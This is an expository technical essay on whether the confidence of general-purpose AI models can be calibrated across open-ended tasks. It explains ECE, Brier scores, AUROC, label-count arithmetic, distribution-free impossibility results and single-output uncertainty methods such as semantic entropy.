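# Calibrating the confidence of general-purpose AI models across open-ended tasks

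## Confidence, calibration and open-ended use

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. If a model attaches a probability of 80% to each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only sixty are correct, it is overconfident. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950) proposed a score for forecasts that give a probability of rain instead of a yes or no, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) brought it to deep learning in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated.

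Those networks sorted pictures and documents into a fixed set of classes, so every input needed the same kind of answer, and the test data included the correct answers. Most of the AI models people now talk to have to give many kinds of answers, and the requests they get don't come with correct answers to check against.

### Models without a task list

A general-purpose model is one its developers did not build for any single job. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the defining trait of foundation models, the large neural networks trained on very varied data and used in today's chatbots and image generators. The same chatbot may draft a lease, repair a web page and explain a blood test.

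European law also defines general-purpose AI models by their breadth. The definition that accompanies the AI Act's *Recital 100* requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but neither it nor the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists those tasks. According to the FAQ, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows that some models may meet these criteria without qualifying, and that others may qualify without meeting them.

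Usage data give some idea of how long such a list would be. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of conversations from November 2025, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sample. By February 2026, Anthropic found that the share of the top ten had fallen to 19%, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations. The mix also changes with the time of year. Anthropic found that the share of conversations about tax was eight times as large on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

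A fixed catalogue can hold most of what people ask AI models to do at work, provided its entries are broad enough. Anthropic sorted conversations into O*NET, an existing American catalogue of work tasks, and almost every work task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. But the most common entry, modifying software to correct errors, covers both a missing bracket and a week's hunt through a payment system, so a success rate for the whole entry would be a poor guide to either. Fixed categories can also miss what people in a particular place do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, raises this problem with OpenAI's 24-category scheme. It also reports that about a fifth of conversations in each country were "expressive", a class separate from asking for information and from handing over a task. Many of those conversations have no obvious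 correct reply.

### Confidence, labels and calibration

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a particular output is correct. A model can state this number in its answer, or software can compute it in other ways. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which they use to mean how widely the model's belief is spread across its possible answers to a question. A measure of uncertainty can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and it is not the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

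A label is a judgement, by a person or an automatic checker, that an output was correct (1) or wrong (0). Tests can supply the label for a piece of code, and a comparison with the known result can supply it for a mathematics problem, but a wedding speech has no such check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that the formulas for calibration do not depend on the kind of task. All the formulas need a confidence and a label, but neither has an agreed definition in open-ended writing when many answers are valid.

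With both inputs in hand, the condition is short. A model is calibrated over a set of cases if, among the outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct, and this holds for every value of p:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. A single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, just as one dry day cannot refute a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model is still wrong on three in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7.

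Guo and colleagues point out that calibration can't be measured exactly from a finite sample, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and the sample may contain only one output, or none, at a given value. Researchers therefore group outputs with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

### Ten answers, worked through

This table shows the confidence and label for each of ten invented short answers. The last column gives the squared difference between the two.

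| Answer | Confidence | Label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

Seven of the ten answers are correct. With each level of confidence as a bin, all four answers at 0.9 are correct, two of the four at 0.7, and one of the two at 0.4.

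A reliability diagram plots these figures, with confidence along the bottom and the share of correct answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.4 are slightly above the line, at 1.0 and 0.5, so the model is underconfident at those levels. It is overconfident at 0.7, where the point is well below the line, at 0.5. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

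Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. Take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignore its sign, weight it by the bin's share of all the answers, and add up:

ECE = (4/10 × 0.1) + (4/10 × 0.2) + (2/10 × 0.1) = 0.14

The result depends on the bins. If everything above 0.5 goes into one bin and the rest into another, the ECE of the same ten answers falls to 0.06, because the underconfidence at 0.9 now offsets part of the overconfidence at 0.7. With a single bin it is 0.02. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. Real evaluations also need far more than ten labels. A model that was perfectly calibrated at 0.7 would still get two or fewer right out of four about one time in three, so the largest gap in the table is hardly evidence of miscalibration.

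The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of the last column, 1.72 / 10 = 0.172, and lower is better. Its main virtue is that it rewards honest probabilities. If a model is right 70% of the time and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, a constant confidence of 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.25, while a constant 0.7 gives 0.21, the lowest score any constant can get. When Brier proposed the score, he wanted one that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed.

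### Calibrated and useless

If we replace all ten confidences in the table with 0.7, the model's overall accuracy, every answer falls into one bin. The average confidence in that bin is 0.7 and seven of the ten answers are correct, so the ECE is exactly zero. This is a perfect score, and better than that of the original confidences.

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones to check first. With the original confidences, she can leave the four answers at 0.9 for last and find all three errors among the other six. The constant lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

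The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The original confidences score 0.79 and the constant scores 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) give the constant-confidence case as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE.

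The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose every correct answer had confidence 0.3 and every wrong one 0.1. The AUROC would be 1, since the order is perfect, but the ECE would be 0.52, which is very high. This problem is much easier to fix. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it. With enough labels, anyone can learn to map 0.3 to nearly 1 and 0.1 to nearly 0. Rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when every answer has confidence 0.7.

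The Brier score depends on both properties, so it ranks the original table (0.172) ahead of the constant (0.21), while ECE ranks them in the opposite order. Brier made the same comparison with ten actual rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3, which matched how often it rained, scored 0.42. His formula adds the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice what today's version would give, and his 0.42 is equivalent to the 0.21 above. He also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, and that to judge their usefulness one must also know how many fall near 0 or 1.

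### Two meanings of a score for a task

People who ask for a calibration score for each task can mean either of two things, and whether such a score is possible depends a good deal on which they mean.

A user who asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office may want the probability that the model's answer is correct, such as 0.85. A model can produce this probability, called a confidence, even for a kind of question that nobody has asked before, but the number is not necessarily reliable. If the answer is wrong, 0.85 may still have been reasonable, because a calibrated model is wrong on about 15 of every 100 answers to which it assigns that confidence.

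Or she may want to know the model's record, which is an ECE of 0.04 over 400 labeled home-office questions. This is a measured calibration error for a task type, a set of jobs that someone has decided to treat as the same kind when counting successes. It describes the 400 questions as a group, so she can't tell from it whether her own answer is wrong. The measurement also requires 400 labels, and when a task type is too rare for that, evaluators can pool several into a domain, a broader group such as tax questions or front-end code. The result then averages over unlike jobs.

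From here on, "confidence" refers only to the probability for one output, and "calibration error" only to the measured record over a set of outputs. Either can exist without the other, but they support each other. For example, a low calibration error on home-office questions is a reason to take a confidence of 0.85 on the next such question seriously.

Measured calibration depends on the choice of question set. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models were moderately overconfident, with average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. But they were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on science trivia, so the overall finding of overconfidence did not hold for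 every set.

The split between overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones persists within a single kind of question. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probabilities from US life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to fall within twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence changed with difficulty, but much less than accuracy did. These models are older than the current ones, and the size of the gaps may have changed since, but a model's calibration error still depends on the mix of easy and hard questions used to measure it.

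Developers publish little about how well their models are calibrated. Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. A few benchmark figures would help, though they would cover only the kinds of questions in the benchmarks.

The question is whether a calibration score, in either sense, can exist for every task that people bring to a general-purpose model, including tasks nobody listed beforehand. Four other approaches are less ambitious. One is to estimate the uncertainty of each output as it appears, without building a record for its task type. Another is to sample jobs from each domain, label them, and calibrate the model domain by domain. Companies can also monitor a deployed model for signs that its performance or its mix of tasks has changed. Finally, people can review all outputs, or only a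 selection with low confidence or high stakes.

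## Can a calibration score exist for every task?

To measure a model's calibration error on a task, an evaluator needs a set of cases that count as that task, a rule for telling correct outputs from wrong ones, enough labels, and some reason to expect future cases to resemble the labeled ones. These are easy to get for questions about US state capitals, because there are only fifty, anyone can look up the answers, and the capitals rarely change. A request that nobody has made before has no past cases, and often no agreed way to judge the output.

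A model can still give a confidence for such a request, but nobody can check the number without cases, a rule and labels.

### Which cases count as the same task

Suppose a freelance translator asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula to calculate her home-office deduction. Her request is both a tax question and a spreadsheet question. If the chatbot gets 70% of tax questions and 95% of spreadsheet formulas right, what is the probability that this formula is correct? The evaluator could look only at spreadsheet formulas for tax, but may have just four of those, none about home offices.

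Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases over which someone computes a probability, and almost any event belongs to several, with different rates. People used to treat the problem mainly as an objection to frequentism, which defines the probability of an outcome as its frequency in some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that other accounts of probability have versions of it, including some that define probability as a degree of belief. On his view, probability is always relative to a class. The translator's formula has one probability of being correct as a tax answer and another as a spreadsheet formula, and knowing this doesn't tell her which probability to act on.

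Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, formally define the problem, which arises when a case belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. (If one did, we could prefer the narrower class, given enough data.) They illustrate it with an old puzzle about a rodeo where 99% of the people present did not pay. The figure was 10% among the former Boy Scouts there and 33% among the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so the class that fits him best contains nobody else. The probability that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which class we use.

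Roth and Tolbert also point out that machine learning does not avoid the problem. Training a model to predict who will pay, or which answers are correct, amounts to letting software choose the groupings.

Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about large numbers of predictions. Suppose two models give probabilities for the same cases and often differ by more than 5 points. The cases where one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's form a reference class, and at least one of the models must be wrong about the average in that class. Labels from the class show which, and correcting the faulty model lowers its Brier score. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the models rarely disagree. In one of their examples, about 34,000 labels (ignoring constant factors) bring two fairly good models within 5 points of each other on 95% of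 cases.

This makes a scoring system that handles thousands of requests much less arbitrary. It doesn't settle any single case, as Roth and Tolbert stress, and the translator's formula could easily be in the remaining 5%. Two models can also agree and both be wrong about a kind of task too rare to affect the averages.

### Right on average and wrong about both parts

An evaluator could avoid choosing a class by putting everything into one. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, explain what goes wrong by contrasting questions about state capitals with requests for academic citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. A language model will probably do much better on the capitals. Here are some invented numbers. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, it is right on 95% of capitals and 45% of citations,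 and it gets equal numbers of each:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70

Suppose a model reports 0.7 confidence in every answer, and is right on 95% of questions about capitals and 45% of questions about citations. If it is asked equal numbers of each, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is underconfident by 25 points on capitals and overconfident by 25 points on citations.

The perfect score also depends on the mix of questions. For a mathematician who asks for nine citations for every capital, the model is right half the time and overconfident by 20 points. For a schoolchild who asks for nine capitals for every citation, the same model is right 90% of the time and underconfident by 20 points.

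Separate confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 would be calibrated for both users and would cut the Brier score on the equal mix from 0.21 to about 0.15. But the same problem can recur within each group. The 45% for citations might be an average of 80% for famous theorems and 10% for obscure ones. An evaluator can keep splitting the groups, but each split leaves fewer labels per group.

Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases but may fail for any particular kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's predicted ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall even if they are wrong for every patient under 25. This can happen only if patients under 25 make up at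 most 5% of the total, so small groups are most at risk.

### How many labels it takes

The number of labels for one success rate comes from a standard formula. If an evaluator labels n randomly chosen outputs and the real success rate is p, the estimate will be within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, 95% of the time. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so an evaluator who knows nothing about p beforehand should plan for that. To get within 5 points:

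n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2

This rounds up to 385 labels. If the evaluator already knew that the success rate was close to 90%, 139 would be enough.

Measuring calibration requires a success rate at each level of confidence, not just an overall one. With ten bins of confidence, that takes 3,850 labels per task type, or 38.5 million labels for 10,000 task types. At five minutes per label, the labeling would take about 3.2 million hours, or a year's work for 1,600 people. Ten thousand is a reasonable number of task types, since Anthropic found more than 3,000 in a single sample, and some of those were very broad.

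Some of this work is avoidable. Bins where the model is nearly always right need fewer labels, many models use only a few levels of confidence, and for code with good tests the labels require only computing time.

Two other things raise the number of outputs needed. First, outputs are spread unevenly over the bins. If only 2% of a model's outputs have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, an evaluator has to go through about 19,000 outputs to find 385 in that range, and a rare task may never produce that many. Second, even with 385 labels, a bin's measured success rate has a 5% chance of being off by more than 5 points when the real rate is near 50%. With ten such bins, the chance that at least one is off by that much is about 40%. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, derive a margin of error that holds for all bins at once and doesn't rely on the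 bell-curve approximation behind the 385. For ten bins with success rates around 50%, their formula gives about 2,000 labels per bin.

With a small sample, an evaluator will often see no failures. A run of successes limits how high the failure rate can be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 straight successes, the failure rate could still be 3%. After 20, it could be 14% (the rule gives 15%). To show that a model fails less than once in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 successes without a failure. When a task has no past cases, n is zero and the failure rate could be anything.

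### What no number of labels can guarantee

So far the obstacle has been the cost of labels. Statisticians have also proved that some guarantees are impossible even with unlimited labels if they must be distribution-free, meaning that they hold however the content of a case relates to whether the output is correct. These results still assume that the labeled cases and the new case are random draws from the same source.

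Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied methods that use n labeled cases to give an interval for the probability that a new case has label 1. The interval must contain that probability for 95% of new cases on average, whatever the source of the data. This requirement is modest, since the method may fail for some cases as long as it succeeds for enough others. Barber proved that the intervals must still stay wide however large n becomes, if no exact case has any real chance of coming up twice.

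The following table gives the minimum average length of a 95% interval, calculated from Barber's formula, when every case has the same probability of being correct.

| Probability that each case is correct | Minimum average length of the interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

An interval from 0 to 1 has length 1 and contains no information, so the first two rows are close to useless. The interval can be short only when the model is almost always right.

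The proof compares two situations. In the first, a fresh coin toss decides whether an answer is correct each time it appears, so every answer has a 0.5 probability of being correct. In the second, someone tossed all the coins beforehand and recorded the result for each answer in an enormous list, so each answer's probability is either 1 or 0. Only seeing the same answer twice can reveal the difference, because a fresh toss may give it a different result the second time. If the list is long enough, repeats almost never occur, and no method can distinguish the two situations. With the list, a valid interval must contain the answer's recorded result, 1 or 0, in at least 95% of cases. The interval must therefore contain the toss's result just as often when the tosses are fresh, even though an interval around 0.5 would have been correct.

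Detommaso and colleagues observe that once the question and answer are fixed, the label may be fixed too, so the probability that the answer is correct may only be 0 or 1. When we give a confidence of 0.85 to the statement that Columbus is the capital of Ohio, we are grouping it with other statements, not saying that it is true 85% of the time.

Text doesn't strictly meet Barber's condition, because people often repeat short questions, and a company could build up a record for "What is the capital of Ohio?" alone. But the argument still works, with slightly weaker numbers, if repeats are rare enough, and long prompts that contain a user's own files almost never repeat.

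### Guarantees for every group

Some methods predict a range for a measured outcome, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, showed that a method whose ranges are valid for each individual patient must give ranges of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that the ranges be right for 95% of the patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

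A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the other 0.5% all fall in a single group that makes up 10% of the population, they are only 5% of that group. The ranges have to be much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, at least when no two patients are exactly alike.

A guarantee for every group of patients is hard to give because it must cover even a group made up largely of patients for whom the method failed. If no two patients are alike, such a group always exists, however odd its definition.

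The problem can become easier when evaluators list the groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. Barber and colleagues showed that the difficulty depends on the list's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the list is. It is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. Good ranges are possible when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of labels from the smallest group. When it is more than about twice the total number of labels, evaluators can do no better than the crude method.

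A catalogue of task types is not very flexible by this measure. Picking out every possible subset of 14 cases requires 16,384 groups, so a list of 10,000 task types has a VC dimension of at most 13. The theorem therefore leaves open a separate guarantee for each type on the list, although someone still has to label the data. It rules out a useful guarantee for every task type that someone might think of afterwards.

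### Why calibration needs bins

Gupta and colleagues start by observing that calibrating a model always means sorting cases into bins and using the share of correct answers in each bin as the confidence for its cases. At one extreme, every case has its own bin, and the confidence is the true probability for that case. At the other, there is one bin and every case gets the overall accuracy, as with the model that gave 0.7 to both capitals and citations.

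They then proved that distribution-free calibration is possible only if the bins are countable, meaning we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A confidence that can take any value between 0 and 1 has too many possible values to number this way. Most outputs then have a value that no other output shares, and a bin with one output gives little information about a success rate.

This matters because some of the most popular methods for correcting confidence don't change the bins. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks, divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number that an evaluator fits to labeled data. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Both methods change the confidence values, but two outputs that had different confidences before the correction still have different confidences afterward.

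The proof that such methods can't guarantee calibration builds on Barber's result. Suppose temperature scaling could guarantee, for 95% of cases, that the corrected confidence is within some margin of the real share of correct answers at that confidence. Then the confidence plus or minus the margin would be a valid interval for that share. Barber's argument about cases that never repeat also applies to confidence values that never repeat. For some sources of data, these intervals must average at least 0.45 in length, so the margin can't be smaller than 0.225, even with unlimited labels.

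Temperature scaling can still work well in practice. It fits only one number, so it needs few labels, and if a model is overconfident in roughly the way the method corrects, the result may be close to calibrated. The theorem rules out a guarantee that it will work for every model and dataset. Evaluators can give that guarantee if they use bins. A model that states its confidence in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, and with enough labels an evaluator can replace each value with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct.

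But the promise is about the average within each bin, and capitals and citations that both get 0.7 share a bin. Barber uses "blur" for the average distance between a case's probability and its bin's average. If every capital has a probability of 0.95 and every citation 0.45, the blur is 0.25. Smaller, more uniform bins reduce the blur, but they need more labels in total.

The guarantee also lapses when new cases come from a different source. Gupta and colleagues show how to repair it if only the mix of cases changes and the model's chance of being right on any given case does not. The evaluator weights each labeled case by dividing that kind of case's share of current use by its share of the labeled data. For the mathematician with nine citations for every capital, each capital counts 0.2 times and each citation 1.8 times, which gives the correct weighted accuracy of 50%. The evaluator can't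 calculate a weight for a new kind of task, because its share of the labeled data is zero.

### If similar tasks have similar success rates

Real tasks, however, are related, unlike the coin tosses in Barber's proof, where two nearly identical answers have nothing to do with each other. If a model knows the capitals of Texas, Maine and Oregon, it very likely knows the capital of Iowa, and we don't need 385 labels about Iowa to think so.

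*Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) shows how much this kind of assumption can help when a model predicts a number, such as a shop's sales next week. The goal is a margin of error that is right for each individual input, for example a level that this shop's sales next week have a 90% chance of staying below. The main assumption is that this level changes gradually, by at most a fixed multiple of any small change in the input's description (a Lipschitz condition). The method estimates the level from the model's past errors on similar inputs. Under some milder technical conditions, the estimates converge on the right level for individual inputs as the amount of data grows. The paper also proves that without the Lipschitz condition, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

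This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which have to allow for every possible source of data, including those with sudden jumps. But even when change is gradual, exploiting it can take many labels. For labels of correct and wrong, Barber quotes a known result that the typical error of a nearest-neighbor estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of features that describe a case. With two features, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. With ten, it takes 4,096 times as many. Language models represent a piece of text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so applying this method directly to them would take an impractical number of labels. If tasks really differ in only a few respects, the error may depend on that smaller number instead, and far fewer labels would be needed.

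For a score to carry over to an unlisted task, we would therefore need a measure of similarity that gives similar tasks similar success rates. We would also need enough labeled tasks similar to the new one, which would be possible only if tasks didn't vary in too many ways.

"What is the capital of Ohio?" and "What was the capital of Ohio in 1811?" are worded almost identically, but the answer to the second is Zanesville, and a model could easily answer one correctly and not the other. A better measure of similarity might account for how much specialist knowledge a task needs or how many steps it involves. An evaluator can test any such measure by setting aside some labeled task types and predicting their success rates from the rest. Some experiments have examined how well this works for actual models. I suspect it works better for similar trivia questions than for a job that combines three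 skills in a new way, like the translator's formula, where even choosing which tasks count as similar is a reference class problem.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Everything above takes the labels for granted, which is reasonable for code with good tests but not for a wedding speech. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that reducing a free-form answer to correct or wrong also loses important nuances. Detommaso and colleagues assume that people have already labeled a set of outputs as good or bad, and they leave the meaning of "good" to whoever uses their method.

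The rule for judging an answer correct can determine whether a model is rated overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model writes a report on a company that contains 20 factual claims, and each claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. If one false claim makes the report wrong, the model's reports are correct 67% of the time. If a report is correct when at least 18 of its 20 claims are true, the figure is 99%. A confidence of 80% is therefore too high under the strict rule and too low under the lenient one. Both rules are reasonable, since a lawyer who has to sign the report may want the strict one, while the lenient one may be enough for someone who wants a quick overview before a meeting.

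A lesson plan or a letter of condolence may contain no claims to count, but an evaluator can still create labels by asking people. For a lesson plan, we could define the label as whether a teacher chosen at random would use it. If six out of ten teachers would, the right confidence is 0.6. This is a valid probability that an evaluator can check, but it depends on the teachers as well as the plan, and a panel from another country might well give a different number. A confidence of 0.6 could mean that every teacher finds the plan mediocre or that the teachers disagree strongly about it.

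If nobody listed a task in advance, nobody has chosen a rule or a panel to judge the results. A model can give its eulogy a 90% chance of being good, but that estimate can't be right or wrong until someone decides who will judge the eulogy and how.

### Which scores can exist

Every output can have a confidence. Given a rule for correctness and enough labels from the whole stream of requests, an evaluator can also calibrate those confidences on average over that stream, though they may still be badly calibrated on particular tasks.

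Researchers can measure a model's calibration error on any defined task type that has a rule for correctness and is common enough to supply a few thousand labels. The result applies to future outputs only while the model and the cases stay much the same. With a large budget, researchers could do this for many task types.

No list of task types can cover every task. With enough labels, a score can be calibrated for any task type named in advance. But no number of labels is enough for all the task types that people might name later, unless success on those tasks is related to success on the labeled ones. A score for an unlisted task is therefore a prediction from other tasks, and its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the new one.

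## Estimating the uncertainty of a single output

Someone who asks an unusual question has to decide whether to rely on the answer without first collecting a few thousand labeled examples. Software can still compute a confidence for that one answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the model's own assessment, further answers to the same question, or the model's internal activations. Developers can also train a model to state better confidences. All of these methods give a number for any output, but they need different resources and fail in different ways.

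### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model already produces the token probabilities, but users can only do it if the developer releases them.

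The product of an answer's token probabilities is usually a poor measure of confidence. If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.13, even if nothing in the answer is doubtful. The product is also the probability of only one exact wording. A model that always names Zanesville as Ohio's capital in 1811 may split its probability between "Zanesville" and "It was Zanesville". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing up uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

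Averaging the token probabilities removes the effect of length. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model reasoned in writing first, and the average covered only the tokens of its final answer. The ECE was 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the final tokens had high probabilities whether the answer was right or wrong. But the AUROC was 0.72, the best of the seven methods compared, so rescaling the probabilities might have corrected much of the calibration error.

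Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same change in up to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In most families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, whether or not it was correct. Among reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, the same thing happened in OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the probabilities stayed spread out in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Müller and colleagues suspect differences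 in training, which they couldn't check because the developers don't publish the details.

Temperature scaling adjusts these probabilities to fit labeled answers, but it helps only if the probabilities still carry information about which answers are right. Suppose a model chooses between two options whose logits differ by 4, which gives the preferred option a probability of 0.98. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.88, and a temperature of 4 lowers it to 0.73. If the gap is 4 for right and wrong answers alike, a temperature of 4 only changes the probability for every answer from 0.98 to 0.73.

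The gap can be very informative on simple tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the contrast, size or shape of figures in simple images. With one temperature fitted for each task, a small Qwen model's confidences were well calibrated on 2,000 new images per task. Among images of equal difficulty, the model was also right more often when the gap was larger. The gap still predicted correctness on complex visual reasoning, but some of the finer patterns from the simple tasks disappeared.

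### Asking the model

Two older methods ask the model to assess its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) proposed P(True), in which a second prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of the token "A" is the confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) proposed asking the model to state a probability in plain text. This takes one short extra request and works even when the developer hides the token probabilities.

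P(True) did worse in later tests. On long scientific answers, Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation between P(True) and accuracy. Because P(True) is itself a token probability, it becomes uninformative when token probabilities do, and many models gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. Stated confidence did no better in instruction-tuned models, which kept repeating a few high values. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.

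*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern for three small models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values. The larger commercial models that Michael and colleagues tested lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not by enough. Asking for a confidence estimate can therefore work for some models, but a user can't assume that it works for a particular one.

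### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used this to improve accuracy by sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common final answer. The share of samples that agree with an answer can also serve as an estimate of confidence in it. Software can compare numerical answers directly, but when answers are sentences, a second model usually checks whether each implies the other. If so, they count as having the same meaning.

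Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, summarizes how widely the meanings are spread. The software samples several answers, groups them into clusters with the same meaning, and computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. Suppose five samples for Ohio's capital in 1811 are "Zanesville", "It was Zanesville", "The capital was Zanesville", "Zanesville was the capital" and "Chillicothe". The clusters contain four answers and one, so

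H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

If all five answers had the same meaning, H would be 0, and if all five had different meanings, it would be ln 5, or 1.61. Without the clustering step, these five different wordings would get the maximum of 1.61 even though four of them agree. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.31 here. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally.

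Entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers are, so a score of 0.31 doesn't mean a 31% chance of error. An evaluator can instead treat the largest cluster's share of the samples, 0.8, as a confidence and check it against labels. With only five samples, this estimate is rough. A model that would answer Zanesville 60% of the time in the long run would still give that answer in all five samples about 8% of the time.

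*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the share of a model's answers that have the same meaning should match accuracy in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the shared meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that meaning would then improve the model's predictions, so training should tend to remove the gap. This requires the model to compute early on how likely it is to end up at each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues proved parts of this argument, and in their experiments base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The match was unreliable after instruction tuning and when base models reasoned step by step before answering.

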